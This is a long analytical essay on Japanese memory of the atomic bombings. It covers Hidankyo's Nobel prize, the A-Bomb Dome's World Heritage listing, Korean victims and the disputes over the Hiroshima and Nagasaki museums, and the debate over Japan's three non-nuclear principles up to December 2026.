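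The message also helped survivors reach an audience abroad that they probably would not have found by presenting the bombings as a Japanese grievance. In 1978 the United Nations headquarters held its first exhibition on the atomic bombings. In 1995 the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appeared before the International Court of Justice. Hiroshima's mayor, Takashi Hiraoka, argued that any use of nuclear weapons would be illegal and spoke of civilian victims "including people from other countries." The court found such use generally contrary to international law, but could not decide whether it would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

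On October 11, 2024, the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo. It credited the testimony of the survivors, known as hibakusha, with helping to establish the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is morally unacceptable. Nobody can measure how much the testimony contributed, since fear of retaliation has also restrained governments. But the taboo depends on knowing what the bombs do to people, and much of that knowledge comes from the hibakusha. Many had to describe their injuries to strangers at a time when being known as a survivor could lose them a job or a marriage.

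Terumi Tanaka, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Nagasaki and lost five relatives, gave the Nobel lecture that December. He explained that Hidankyo had always demanded both the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation for the victims from the Japanese state, which had started the war. Departing from his text, he repeated that the state had paid nothing for the dead. The movement with the best claim to speak for the victims had thus never regarded Japan only as a victim.

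### The A-Bomb Dome as World Heritage

In the 1990s campaigners sought international recognition for the Dome through the World Heritage List, which the United Nations cultural organization UNESCO keeps for places of value to all humanity. Only governments can nominate places, and Japan's government at first refused because the Dome was too recent to be protected as a historic site. According to the City of Hiroshima's *Registration on the World Heritage List*, a petition with 1,653,996 signatures persuaded the Diet, and the government changed the rules in March 1995 and nominated the Dome that September. The nomination described the Dome as a "universal monument for all mankind."

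The committee met in Mérida, Mexico, in December 1996, almost two years after the Smithsonian had cancelled its exhibit. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *A-bomb Dome and Itsukushima Shrine are added to list of World Heritage* (2018), which reprints a report from the time, the United States let the decision go through and then stated that it could not support it. *Hiroshima Genbaku Dome* (Kloosterman, 2015) gives the text of the statement, in which the American delegates called Japan a close friend but complained of a "lack of historical perspective." They argued that nobody could understand the tragedy of Hiroshima without the events that came before the United States used atomic weapons "to end World War II." They also thought that war sites did not belong on the list.

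China's delegates said that other Asian countries had suffered the greatest losses in the war, and that a few people still denied this and might use the Dome's listing "for harmful purpose." They expressed reservations and took no position on the decision. American officials had lobbied against the Dome beforehand, but Kloosterman found no sign that China had. Kloosterman thinks the American government mainly feared another outcry like the one over the *Enola Gay*, while the Chinese government mainly wanted to look like a peaceful neighbor.

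Whatever their motives, China and the United States both had a reasonable complaint. Hiroshima had been a military center since the 1890s, and a nomination that presented the Dome only as evidence of the bombing left this out. But the Americans wanted to add context that led to their own conclusion, since the phrase "to end World War II" depends on one answer to the question historians were still debating. China's objection justified a better description of the Dome but did not justify leaving it off the list.

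UNESCO had faced a similar problem with Auschwitz, which it listed in 1979 and has described as a symbol of "humanity's cruelty to its fellow human beings." In 2007, at Poland's request, the World Heritage Committee added the words "German Nazi" to the site's name so that nobody would think the camp had been Polish. The Dome's official name is still "Hiroshima Peace Memorial (Genbaku Dome)," and in its short description of the site UNESCO calls the bomb a force "created by humankind" without naming the United States.

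## Korean victims and Japanese aggression in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki museums

The phrase "only bombed nation" leaves out the thousands of Koreans who died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, and the Japanese government had brought many of these people to the two cities to work or fight. To explain their deaths, the cities' bomb museums would have had to explain Japan's empire, which they long avoided doing. Since the 1980s people in both cities have argued over how much Korean suffering and Japanese aggression the museums should show.

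### Why Koreans were there and how many died

Many Koreans had moved to Japan to find work. From 1939 Japan also mobilized Koreans for its factories, under programs that officials called "recruitment," "official job placement" and later "conscription." The army drafted others. *One year after the renewal of the Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2* (Akechi, 2020) describes Kwak Kwi-hoon, whom the army drafted in Korea and sent to Hiroshima. His military pocketbook gives his name as Tadahiro Matsuyama, because colonial policy had forced him to take a Japanese name.

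Nobody knows how many Koreans died. Kim (2008), in *Pacifism or Peace Movement?*, writes that about 50,000 Koreans experienced the bombing in Hiroshima and 20,000 in Nagasaki. About 20,000 of those in Hiroshima and 10,000 of those in Nagasaki then returned to Korea or stayed in Japan, which implies about 30,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 10,000 in Nagasaki. The inscription on Hiroshima's Korean monument gives 20,000 Korean deaths in the city, and the lowest estimates are between 5,000 and 8,000.

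The high estimates look doubtful. A volume that the two cities compiled in 1979 estimated that only 25,000 to 28,000 Koreans experienced the bombing in Hiroshima. If 140,000 of the city's 350,000 people died by the end of 1945, and Koreans died at the same 40 percent rate, then 10,000 to 11,000 Koreans died. For the monument's figure to be right, the bomb must have killed more than seven in ten of the Koreans in Hiroshima, or the 1979 volume must have badly undercounted them. Even by the lowest estimates, Koreans were by far the largest group of victims from outside Japan.

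### A monument across the road

In 1970 Korean residents of Japan asked to put a monument to the Korean dead in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. The city refused, so they built it across the road, as Kingston (2019) recounts in *Renewing and Reframing Hiroshima*. The monument is a stone turtle with a tall obelisk on its back. The city did not allow it into the park until 1999. On May 21, 2023, during a summit in Hiroshima, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, laid flowers there, the first time leaders of the two countries had visited the monument together.

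Korean survivors also had to fight for medical help. Japan gives recognized survivors a certificate that entitles them to free medical care and often a monthly allowance, but for years it refused to help survivors living abroad. In 1972 Son Jin-doo, a South Korean who had come to Japan for treatment, sued for a certificate, and in 1978 he won in the Supreme Court. But by then officials had decided that survivors would lose their allowances when they left Japan, so a certificate did little for Koreans who went home.

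Kwak challenged that rule. In 2002 the Osaka High Court ruled in his favor, holding that "survivors are survivors wherever they are," and the government began paying allowances abroad. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to cover the full medical costs of survivors abroad. That ruling came 43 years after Son's suit, too late for most of them. About 23,000 Korean survivors went home after the war, by Kim's figures, but in March 2018 only 2,241 people in South Korea held the certificate.

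In November 2020, the city of Hiroshima changed the wording of its museum's panel on this history. Tetsuo Kaneko, of an anti-nuclear organization, had argued that visitors should learn that some of the government's policies had been mistaken. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum revises panel explanation* (2020), officials maintained that the old text had not been incorrect and mentioned a word limit.

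### Hiroshima's "Aggressor Corner"

The Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum opened in 1955. When the historian Kingston first visited in 1981, it showed almost nothing but the bomb's terrible effects on the city and its people. It did not explain the war or mention Nagasaki or the firebombing of other Japanese cities. The bomb seemed to have come "out of the blue," like a natural disaster.

In 1985 the city announced that it would renovate the museum. Citizens' groups asked it to include Hiroshima's history as a military base and center of arms production, and in July 1987 officials agreed to cover the base. The next month organizations supporting Korean survivors asked the city to include the survivors' suffering too. Officials then planned a *Kagaisha* Corner, or Aggressor Corner, which would deal with Japan's responsibility in Asia and explain why Koreans had been in Hiroshima.

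When the local newspaper reported the plan, conservatives protested, including organizations of survivors and bereaved families. One city council member said that classifying "our fellow countrymen" as "victimizers" would leave a deep scar on Japanese children. The local director of an ultranationalist party denied that Japan had fought a war of aggression. City officials stopped meeting the citizens' groups because, according to Kim, they were "scared of right-wing nationalists." Their fear had some basis, since a right-wing youth had murdered the leader of the Japan Socialist Party in 1960. In May 1988 the planning committee dropped the corner.

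A city official had told the committee that visitors might come to see the bombing as "an inevitable outcome of such aggression," and that this would disturb the souls of the dead. Visitors might have thought so, since Americans often defend the bombing by pointing to Pearl Harbor. The American veterans who opposed the Smithsonian's first script similarly feared that visitors who saw the children's belongings would condemn the bombing. In both countries, people wanted to keep true information out of a museum because of what visitors might conclude from it.

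### What the museum added in 1994

The idea of covering Japan's aggression remained under consideration after the proposed corner was rejected. Takashi Hiraoka, a former journalist who had written about Korean survivors, became mayor of Hiroshima in 1991. In 1993 a new committee, mostly historians, began preparing panels for the museum's east building. Some members worried that visitors would conclude that the bombs had "liberated Asia from Japan's aggression." At Hiraoka's suggestion, the title of the main panel changed from "Hiroshima and the War" to "Hiroshima Before and After the Bombing."

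Kim takes the new title as a sign of growing awareness of Japan's aggression, which is odd because the title no longer mentions the war. Kim also argues, more convincingly, that conservatives could tolerate some franker panels as part of an unspoken compromise because they had already defeated the Aggressor Corner. A January 1994 newspaper report on the plans caused no outcry.

The east building opened in June 1994, with panels and a diorama about the wartime city near the entrance. Visitors learned that Hiroshima had been a headquarters for troops fighting in China and elsewhere, and that soldiers and Korean forced laborers were among the dead. These additions opened four months before the Asian Games of October 1994, so criticism from Korean and Chinese visitors during the games cannot have prompted them, though people in Hiroshima often credit it, as the historian Robert Jacobs told Kingston.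 The city may have been thinking of the visitors it expected.

The new texts were much franker than the old display, but they were still cautious about how the war began. Visitors read on one panel that the Manchurian Incident of 1931 had "led to the Japanese army's engagement in armed conflict in China," and that by 1937 this had become a full-scale war. The panel omitted the fact that Japanese officers had staged the incident to justify seizing Manchuria. The panel on forced labor was more direct. It explained that Koreans and other minorities had to work in military factories under extremely harsh conditions, and that many of them died in the bombing.

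The Japan Times reported in August 2005 that the museum's Japanese and English explanations sometimes differed on Japan's role in the war. One visitor who compared them that summer thought the English text was clear about Japan's invasion of Asia and its mistreatment of Chinese and Koreans, while the Japanese text was vaguer. If so, Japanese visitors, who most needed to read about Japan's aggression, got the weaker version. The museum had 1.51 million Japanese visitors and about 430,000 from abroad in the year to March 2019, and more Japanese schools take their pupils there than anywhere else.

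### The 2019 renovation

The Hiroshima museum finished its next renovation on April 25, 2019. It was the first major change to the main building's displays since 1991, according to Horimukai's *My Visit to Newly Renovated Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum*. The museum's director, Kenji Shiga, said in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum seeks to better convey reality of A-bombing* that he wanted to convey the lives of the victims.

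Visitors now begin with a very large photograph of a street in Hiroshima before the bomb and another of the smoldering ruins. In the middle of the room, a video on a model of the city shows the bomber approaching and everything disappearing in a fireball. A long, dark hallway then leads to a photograph of a bandaged girl. Beyond it are singed school bags, torn clothes and a child's tricycle. The curators have put photographs of many victims beside their belongings and explained who the victims were and what they were doing when the bomb exploded.

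The section on foreign victims, "Away from Home," has 16 items, including a copy of Kwak's pocketbook. Kingston thinks it is better than anything the museum had before but still inadequate, because it groups thousands of Koreans with a handful of American prisoners, a few German priests, three Russian families and some students from elsewhere in Asia. Jacobs, who advised on the renovation, said several committee members had wanted panels specifically on Korean survivors. Some older members objected strongly and insisted on presenting survivors abroad as one group. The political scientist Kim Yeongho pointed out to Akechi that the new exhibits omit survivors in North Korea.

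The permanent exhibition covers Japan's war in its last part, mostly on touchscreens. One panel refers to the "Nanjing Massacre," the killing of Chinese civilians and prisoners after Japanese troops took the city in December 1937, and acknowledges that children were among the victims. Other texts cover Hiroshima's part in every major Japanese campaign since the 1890s and state that many Koreans worked in Japan against their will. Kingston found a great deal to read there but saw nobody else reading it, and tour groups were by then hurrying toward the exit.

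| Hiroshima museum | What visitors see first | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | The destruction of the city | Japan's war and the bombing of Nagasaki, which the museum left out |
| 1994 to 2019 | The wartime city, its troops and its arms factories | How the war in China began, which the text left vague |
| Since 2019 | Hiroshima before and after the bomb, then the victims' belongings | Japan's war in Asia and most of the material on forced labor, which come near the exit |

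A woman from Hiroshima told Kingston that she preferred the 1994 version because it confronted visitors with Japan's responsibility at the start. Kingston sympathizes but considers the 2019 version the best of the three because it contains more about Japan's wrongdoing and about life under the wartime government. He is probably right for visitors who can spend two and a half hours in the museum, as he did, but a school group on a short visit would have learned more about the war from the 1994 version.

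### Nagasaki in 1996

Nagasaki opened a new Atomic Bomb Museum in April 1996. The curators had planned to include photographs of the Nanjing Massacre, of Unit 731, which tested biological weapons on prisoners, and of the "comfort women," whom the Japanese military forced into brothels. Hein and Takenaka describe in *Exhibiting World War II in Japan and the United States* how nationalist groups that had been campaigning against school textbooks began campaigning against the museum too.

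The most detailed account of the dispute comes from Noboru Sakiyama, an opponent of the changes who runs a small museum in Nagasaki about human rights and peace. It appears in *How "Nanjing Massacre" was distorted into "Nanjing Incident" at Nagasaki A-bomb museum* (2026), published by Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, which has its own reasons for publicizing the subject. Sakiyama said that before the museum opened, the city gave in to conservative politicians and replaced a photograph of the massacre with one of Japanese troops entering Nanjing. Progressive groups objected, so the museum substituted a still from a film in which soldiers drove residents toward the places where they would be killed. In the month of the opening, more than a hundred trucks with loudspeakers drove around the city hall and the museum in protest. A group set up to "correct" the exhibits sued. Later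 that year the city announced it would remove the disputed photographs, texts and videos.

The removal was incomplete. A long wall chart of the years from 1931 to 1945 kept an entry for December 1937 that read, "Nanjing was occupied; a massacre occurred." The entry for August 1937, eight years before the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, recorded that naval aircraft had taken off from Omura, near Nagasaki, to bomb Nanjing.

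After their success in Nagasaki, the nationalists began a campaign against Peace Osaka, a museum about the American air raids on Osaka. The museum also covered Japan's aggression, and its first panel acknowledged the hardship that Japanese people had caused in Asia and the Pacific. According to Hein and Takenaka, the staff responded by withdrawing worksheets for schoolchildren and telling survivors who gave talks there to keep to their personal experiences. Hein and Takenaka thought this attempt to avoid controversy was a mistake, because the museum had experts and local supporters who could have defended it.

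### Nagasaki's new exhibits

Nagasaki is replacing the exhibits again. In the autumn of 2025 the city proposed changing the entry on the massacre to "the Nanjing Incident," adding the words "in which large numbers of civilians and prisoners of war were killed." Officials presented the updated materials to the museum's advisory council on November 27, 2026, and expect to finish the work by mid-March 2027. According to Xinhua's *Nagasaki A-bomb museum begins replacing "Nanjing Massacre" with "Nanjing Incident"* (2026), they pointed out that mainstream textbooks and Japan's foreign ministry use the term "Nanjing Incident." Several council members warned that the change could bring criticism from abroad. Another member, Masamitsu Watanabe, heads the group that has campaigned against the exhibits since 1996.

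China's foreign ministry objected as soon as the city published the draft in June. Takakage Fujita, a Japanese campaigner, told Xinhua that the new term denies the aggressive nature of the massacre. But other parts of the draft describe Japan's aggression more frankly than the old text did. Ryall (2026), in *Japan museum under fire for 'rewriting history' with Nanking 'incident' label*, notes that the city now calls Japan's attack on China an "invasion." The old text described Japan's army in Manchuria as trying to expand its influence, while the draft describes it as continuing its aggression in northern China, according to Yan (2026), in *日本长崎企图修改南京大屠杀表述*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. At least one council member complained that the revised wording was subjective and not neutral.

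Dropping the word "massacre" is a concession to people who deny that one happened. Hiroshima's museum uses the word, so Nagasaki could have kept it. But the new sentence specifies who died, which the old one did not. Removing the wall chart seems a greater loss. Sakiyama fears young visitors will not be able to piece the same history together from separate panels. He also says the city plans to turn the area where videos now show Japan's aggression into a lounge.

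Nagasaki City's *長崎原爆資料館展示更新実施設計* (2026), the detailed design for the renewal, covers the war in a section called "Two World Wars." Visitors will start with the First World War and the attempts to outlaw war that followed, then move on to Japan's seizure of Manchuria, the war in China and Pearl Harbor. After that, they will read about the decision to use the bomb and the people who opposed it. Another display will cover Nagasaki's arms industry, with photographs of the battleship *Musashi* and of a torpedo of the type Japanese aircraft used at Pearl Harbor.

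In 2023, the city's advisers had discussed the reasons for starting with the First World War. In the minutes of that meeting, Nagasaki City's *令和5年度長崎原爆資料館運営審議会第2回小委員会議事録* (2023), a member argues that countries promised after 1918 not to resort to war, then fought another world war and ended it with a weapon of mass destruction. This is good history, and it makes clear that Japan's actions in the 1930s violated an agreed order. The design also presents the American firebombing and atomic bomb as violations of international law and humanity. But beginning with European imperialism and poison gas also makes the war look like a failure of the whole world, which leaves less room for what Japan did to China and Korea.

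Visitors will reach this section only after seeing the stopped clock, the damage and the injuries, and after passing a rest area. Many children may not look at it. Nagasaki City's *令和6年度第2回長崎原爆資料館運営審議会議事録* (2024) records a council member's remark that primary school pupils often walk straight past the war history section of the present museum. A model showing the number of nuclear warheads was one of the exhibits that local pupils rated highly in a city workshop, so designers may be able to hold children's attention better with something other than wall text.

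### Does a bomb museum have to explain the war?

Satoko Oka Norimatsu, director of the Peace Philosophy Centre, argues in *We need an alternative peace museum in Hiroshima* (2020) that the renovated museum treats the bombing as a sudden tragedy in the peaceful lives of innocent people. According to Norimatsu, it leaves out Japan's invasions, Hiroshima's part in them, and American responsibility for the bombing.

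Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because the east building covers Japan's invasions and the city's military role. Kingston found nearly the opposite fault in the museum's treatment of the United States. One panel attributes the bombing to an American wish to limit Soviet influence and justify the bomb's cost, and he thought the account of the war's end blamed the United States alone for not ending it sooner. Norimatsu is more convincing about what visitors are likely to remember. The Japanese government's guide, MLIT's *Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum*, recommends that first-time visitors see the main building, which holds the victims' belongings.

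Defenders of the museums reply that a museum about the victims of a bomb does not have to cover the rest of the war. A member of Hiroshima's planning committee argued this in 1987, when the city was considering the Aggressor Corner. It is a good argument, because a singed school bag shows what a nuclear weapon does to a child, whichever country started the war, and bereaved families do not go to a memorial to read about the Japanese army's crimes. One person told Kim that the progressives' proposals had sounded as if the victims had "died for nothing."

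The Korean victims pose a problem for this argument, because even a museum devoted entirely to victims has to explain why Kwak was in Hiroshima, and that requires discussing Japan's rule over Korea and its war in China. Keisaburo Toyonaga, who has long supported Korean survivors, told Akechi that they experienced the bombing because of the Japanese government's policy and that the museum still does not make this clear enough. The museums also teach schoolchildren, who may not hear much about the war elsewhere. Sakiyama says that many young visitors to his own museum first learned about Japan's aggression in Asia there.

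Some people in the bombed cities have faced Japan's guilt, and it would be unfair to judge them by the exhibits alone. The poet Sadako Kurihara, a Hiroshima survivor, wrote in the 1970s that when Japanese people say "Hiroshima," others answer with Pearl Harbor, Nanjing and the burning of women and children in Manila. She was also an early critic of the phrase "only bombed nation." In his 1991 Peace Declaration, Hiraoka said that Japan had inflicted "great suffering and despair" on the peoples of Asia and the Pacific and that there could be no excuse. A Japanese survivor told Kim in 2007 that the Japanese victims had also been aggressors toward the Korean victims, and that "we did not care to consider them as one of us."

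Such statements are braver than anything in the 1994 panels, but they reach far fewer people than the museums do, and the people who made them did not always get the exhibits they wanted. Iccho Itoh was mayor of Nagasaki in 1996, when the city agreed to take down the photographs. Sakiyama remembers him saying that the city's appeals for nuclear abolition would never reach the world "without our own reflection."

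## Japan's three non-nuclear principles and the American nuclear umbrella

Japan's government calls each year for the abolition of nuclear weapons, yet it relies on American ones for protection. If the memory of Hiroshima binds Japan to anything, it should be to the three non-nuclear principles, its policy of not possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. Japan has kept the first two since 1967. Its leaders have treated the third more loosely, at first in secret, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is now considering a written exception to it.

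### Sato's promise and the umbrella

Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the principles in the Diet on December 11, 1967. The United States was about to return the Ogasawara Islands, which it had held since the war, and the Socialist leader asked whether it could bring nuclear weapons back there. Sato answered that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or let anyone bring them in.

In December 1964, three years before he announced the three non-nuclear principles, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that if other countries had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. China had tested its first atomic bomb that October, a few weeks before Sato took office. In January 1965 he went to Washington, where President Lyndon Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. According to records that Japan's foreign ministry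 released in 2008, Sato told the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that in a war with China he expected the United States to retaliate immediately with nuclear weapons, and suggested that weapons at sea could be ready at once.

The American promise to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, is known as the nuclear umbrella, or extended deterrence. It works only if an enemy believes Washington would risk a nuclear attack on American cities to protect Japanese ones. Nobody can prove this in advance, so Japanese governments keep asking for reassurance.

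In January 1968 Sato presented the principles as one part of a four-part nuclear policy. The other three parts were reliance on the American deterrent, work toward disarmament, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. He resisted opposition demands for a Diet resolution on the principles alone, since that would have separated them from the umbrella. His party gave way in November 1971, when it wanted two opposition parties to take part in the vote on the return of Okinawa.

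Sato shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, five years after signing a document that contradicted the third principle. In his lecture he described Japan as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing and linked its nuclear policy to that experience.

### The Okinawa understanding of 1969

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and kept hundreds of nuclear weapons there. Sato wanted the islands back without the weapons, but American commanders wanted to be able to bring the weapons back in a crisis. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon publicly promised Sato that he would return Okinawa in a way that respected Japan's policy. Their joint statement referred to "the particular sentiment of the Japanese people against nuclear weapons." The Americans had removed the weapons by the time Japan regained the islands in May 1972.

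Sato and Nixon also signed a secret minute. Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar and Sato's private envoy, had negotiated it with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The two leaders signed it in a small room next to the Oval Office, on the pretext of looking at works of art. Nixon stated that in a "great emergency" the United States would need to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa or move them through it, after consulting Japan. Sato promised that Japan would agree "without delay." The minute also listed nuclear storage sites that the Americans would keep ready, including Kadena air base.

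Wakaizumi revealed all this in a book in 1994, but Japanese governments went on denying it. In December 2009 Sato's son disclosed that the family had the minute, which Sato had kept at home. An expert panel appointed by Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada reported the following March. It hesitated to call the minute a secret agreement in the full sense, because it found no sign that Sato had told his successors. But it also found that earlier governments had tacitly let American ships bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. Washington held that a ship carrying nuclear weapons did not "introduce" them into Japan by visiting. Tokyo avoided challenging this, and assured the public that since Washington had never asked for permission to bring weapons in, none had come in.

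Sato's secrecy is evidence that the memory of the bombings had political force, since he would not have needed the excuse of viewing art to hide a promise that voters would accept. That memory limited what he could admit more than what he was willing to do. The United States did, however, remove its nuclear weapons from Okinawa, as the public part of the agreement promised.

### Why Japan stays outside the ban treaty

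The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that by late 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. Neither Japan nor any nuclear-armed state has joined.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from encouraging anyone else to do so. A country under the nuclear umbrella wants its ally to threaten nuclear retaliation, so Japan could hardly join the treaty and stay under the umbrella. Japan's government prefers to work through the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have joined. Since 1994 it has also submitted a yearly resolution to the United Nations General Assembly calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

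Survivors have asked the government to at least attend the ban treaty's meetings as an observer. On November 24, 2026, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced that Japan would not send an observer to the treaty's first review conference. Jiji Press's *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026) quotes him explaining that the treaty was "not consistent with our country's nuclear deterrence policy" and that attending "would send the wrong message." News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* reports that he also said a world without nuclear weapons required the involvement of the countries that have them.

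The first reason explains why Japan does not join the treaty, but not why it stayed away as an observer, since observers take on no obligations. Germany and Norway, which rely on American nuclear weapons through NATO, both sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022 and 2023. Motegi's point about the nuclear-armed states is true, but an observer could have made it at the conference. The remaining reason is the "wrong message," presumably the fear that China or North Korea would take Japan's presence as a sign of doubt about the umbrella. A Japanese observer would also have heard the conference condemn nuclear deterrence, which Japan's defense policy relies on. On December 4 the conference adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts," according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*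 (2026).

Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, called Motegi's position "clearly contrary to the wishes" of the survivors. Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor who now lives in Canada, had traveled to New York for the conference. In Jiji Press's *A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks* (2026), she says that the government has "a special responsibility" to tell the world what survivors experienced and is not trying to listen to them. Her criticism does not answer Motegi's claim that Japan needs the umbrella. Matsui had tried to answer it in his Peace Declaration in August, arguing that relying on deterrence "simply pushes a world without nuclear weapons further into the distance," as ABC News reported. Motegi had in mind an attack that might come in the next few years, while Matsui was thinking of what happens if every government reasons like Motegi for decades.

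### The review under Takaichi

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. In an earlier book, she supported the first two principles but called the third unrealistic for a country that depends on American nuclear weapons, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Her government is revising Japan's National Security Strategy and two related defense documents, which the cabinet last adopted in December 2022. Brookings' *Japan's national security* attributes the early revision to a worsening security environment. In the 2022 strategy, Japan pledged to keep observing the three principles.

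In *「非核三原則見直し」の何が問題なのか*, the disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) describes how the pledge came into question. In November 2025 Takaichi declined to tell the Diet that the new strategy would keep it. The next month one of her advisers told reporters that he personally believed Japan should have nuclear weapons. In June 2026 her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, proposed a "realistic" examination of the third principle, while her own Liberal Democratic Party's proposals did not mention the principles.

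On August 6, 2026, Takaichi attended the Hiroshima ceremony for the first time as prime minister. She said that Japan had maintained the principles but did not commit to keeping them. Her Japanese wording differed only slightly from that of earlier prime ministers, who had used open-ended forms of the verb for "uphold," while she used one that describes the present state. She also promised "a realistic approach" toward a world in which nobody uses nuclear weapons.

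She repeated in the Diet on October 14 that the government was upholding the principles, but said there was room to consider how the new documents should word them. According to Kawasaki, she has ruled out both Japanese nuclear weapons and nuclear sharing, in which a country trains its own forces to use an ally's weapons. He concludes that the real issue is whether American ships carrying nuclear weapons may visit Japanese ports.

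In early November Japanese media began reporting that the government was considering an emergency exception to the third principle. It would keep the three principles and write the exception into the new documents, according to sources quoted in Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The model for the exception was an answer Okada gave in the Diet in March 2010, eight days after his panel reported on the secret agreements. Okada said that if Japan's security ever depended on letting an American ship with nuclear weapons make a temporary port call, the government of the day would have to decide, at the risk of its political future, and explain itself to the public. Every government since, including Takaichi's, has kept to this answer.

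As of December 5, 2026, the cabinet had not adopted an exception. Its decision to stay away from the ban treaty's conference was final, but everything about the principles remained a plan or a proposal:

- The government's panel of outside experts had drafted advice to keep the "basic philosophy" of the principles, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026). The panel expected to hold its last meeting as early as December 7.
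- The draft would also record that some people wanted to discuss the ban on admitting weapons, and the government hoped to finish the documents by December 18. Both details come from Japanese reports relayed by China Central Television, the Chinese state broadcaster.
- The government was considering removing a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which relays a report in the *Asahi Shimbun*, notes that this had raised doubts even within the ruling party.

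### What a written exception would change

On one view, a written exception would change very little, since Okada's answer has been government policy for sixteen years. It would also be more honest than Sato's minute, because voters could read it and object.

But Okada described a government breaking a rule in a crisis, without permission in advance, and staking its survival on the public's forgiveness. If the National Security Strategy contained an exception, the government would not be breaking a rule and would risk much less. Yamakawa, a 90-year-old Nagasaki survivor, made a similar point in *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026), a report by the local television station NCC. He said that once you create an exception, it gains power, and he wanted the government to put its effort into preventing such an emergency.

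How much an exception would allow would depend on its wording. Okada spoke of a temporary port call. According to Kyodo News, cited in Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), a senior official who briefed reporters on November 10 spoke more broadly of allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies. That broader exception could cover weapons stored on land, which Okada had not mentioned.

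Port calls by nuclear-armed American ships have been a mostly theoretical question since 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines. That may change because the United States is developing a nuclear-armed, sea-launched cruise missile. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a hostile column for Xinhua, predicts that vessels carrying the missile will need to call regularly at American bases in Japan. Regular visits would be hard to describe as an emergency, so the exception under discussion might not cover them.

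Supporters of a change argue that it would make the umbrella more credible. If Japan depends on American nuclear weapons, it seems odd to bar the ships that carry them from its ports when war is near. Yet the military benefit of admitting the weapons looks small, because the United States can already retaliate on Japan's behalf with long-range bombers and with missiles launched from its own territory or from submarines in the open ocean. The main benefit would be political, as a sign to Washington and Beijing that Japan accepts what the umbrella involves. Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, argued in The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026) that the government should leave the issue out of the new documents.

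Another objection is procedural. The Diet has repeatedly endorsed the principles since 1971, and Kawasaki argues that one cabinet should not alter them without a debate there. He notes that the current session ends on December 12. If that date holds and the cabinet adopts the documents on December 18, it will do so six days after the session ends.

### Two lessons from one memory

Both sides in this argument invoke the memory of Hiroshima. When Matsui asked the government to attend the conference, he appealed to Japan "as the world's only country to have suffered atomic bombings." Toshio Tamogami, a former head of Japan's air force, cited the same fact in a speech in Hiroshima on the anniversary of the bombing in August 2009, but he said it was a reason for Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, so that it would not suffer a third atomic bombing.

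Few Japanese politicians go as far as Tamogami, but a milder version of his argument is close to official policy. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, Prime Minister Kishida, whose family comes from the city, took the other G7 leaders to the museum and the cenotaph. In a statement named after the city, the leaders called for a world without nuclear weapons but added that, as long as such weapons exist, they should "deter aggression and prevent war and coercion." Thurlow called the summit a failure.

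The two sides agree about whose deaths count but disagree about what would have prevented them. Matsui and Thurlow believe the people of Hiroshima died because the bomb existed, so nuclear weapons must be abolished. Supporters of deterrence believe they died because the United States could drop the bomb without fear of retaliation, so Japan must never again lack protection. Both counterfactuals are plausible. But the argument for protection is weaker if the account begins before August 6, since Japan could also have avoided the bombing by not going to war. The argument for abolition is incomplete too, because Japan would have little to rely on for protection while China and North Korea keep their weapons.

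### Alliance, cost and treaty duties

Japan might have stayed non-nuclear even if nobody had bombed Hiroshima. The American umbrella gave it much of the protection that its own weapons would have provided, and Washington did not want it to build any. Between 1968 and 1970, scholars working for the cabinet's research office secretly studied whether Japan should build a bomb. They concluded that it could make a few, but that a force large enough to deter anyone would be expensive, isolate Japan diplomatically, and still leave its crowded cities exposed to a handful of hydrogen bombs. Memory of the bombings did not settle the matter by itself. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, partly because some conservatives wanted to keep the nuclear option open.

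These reasons account well for the first two principles. They do much less to explain the third:

| | Japan building its own weapons | Japan admitting American weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Forbidden | Allowed, if the United States keeps control of them |
| Financial cost to Japan | High | Low |
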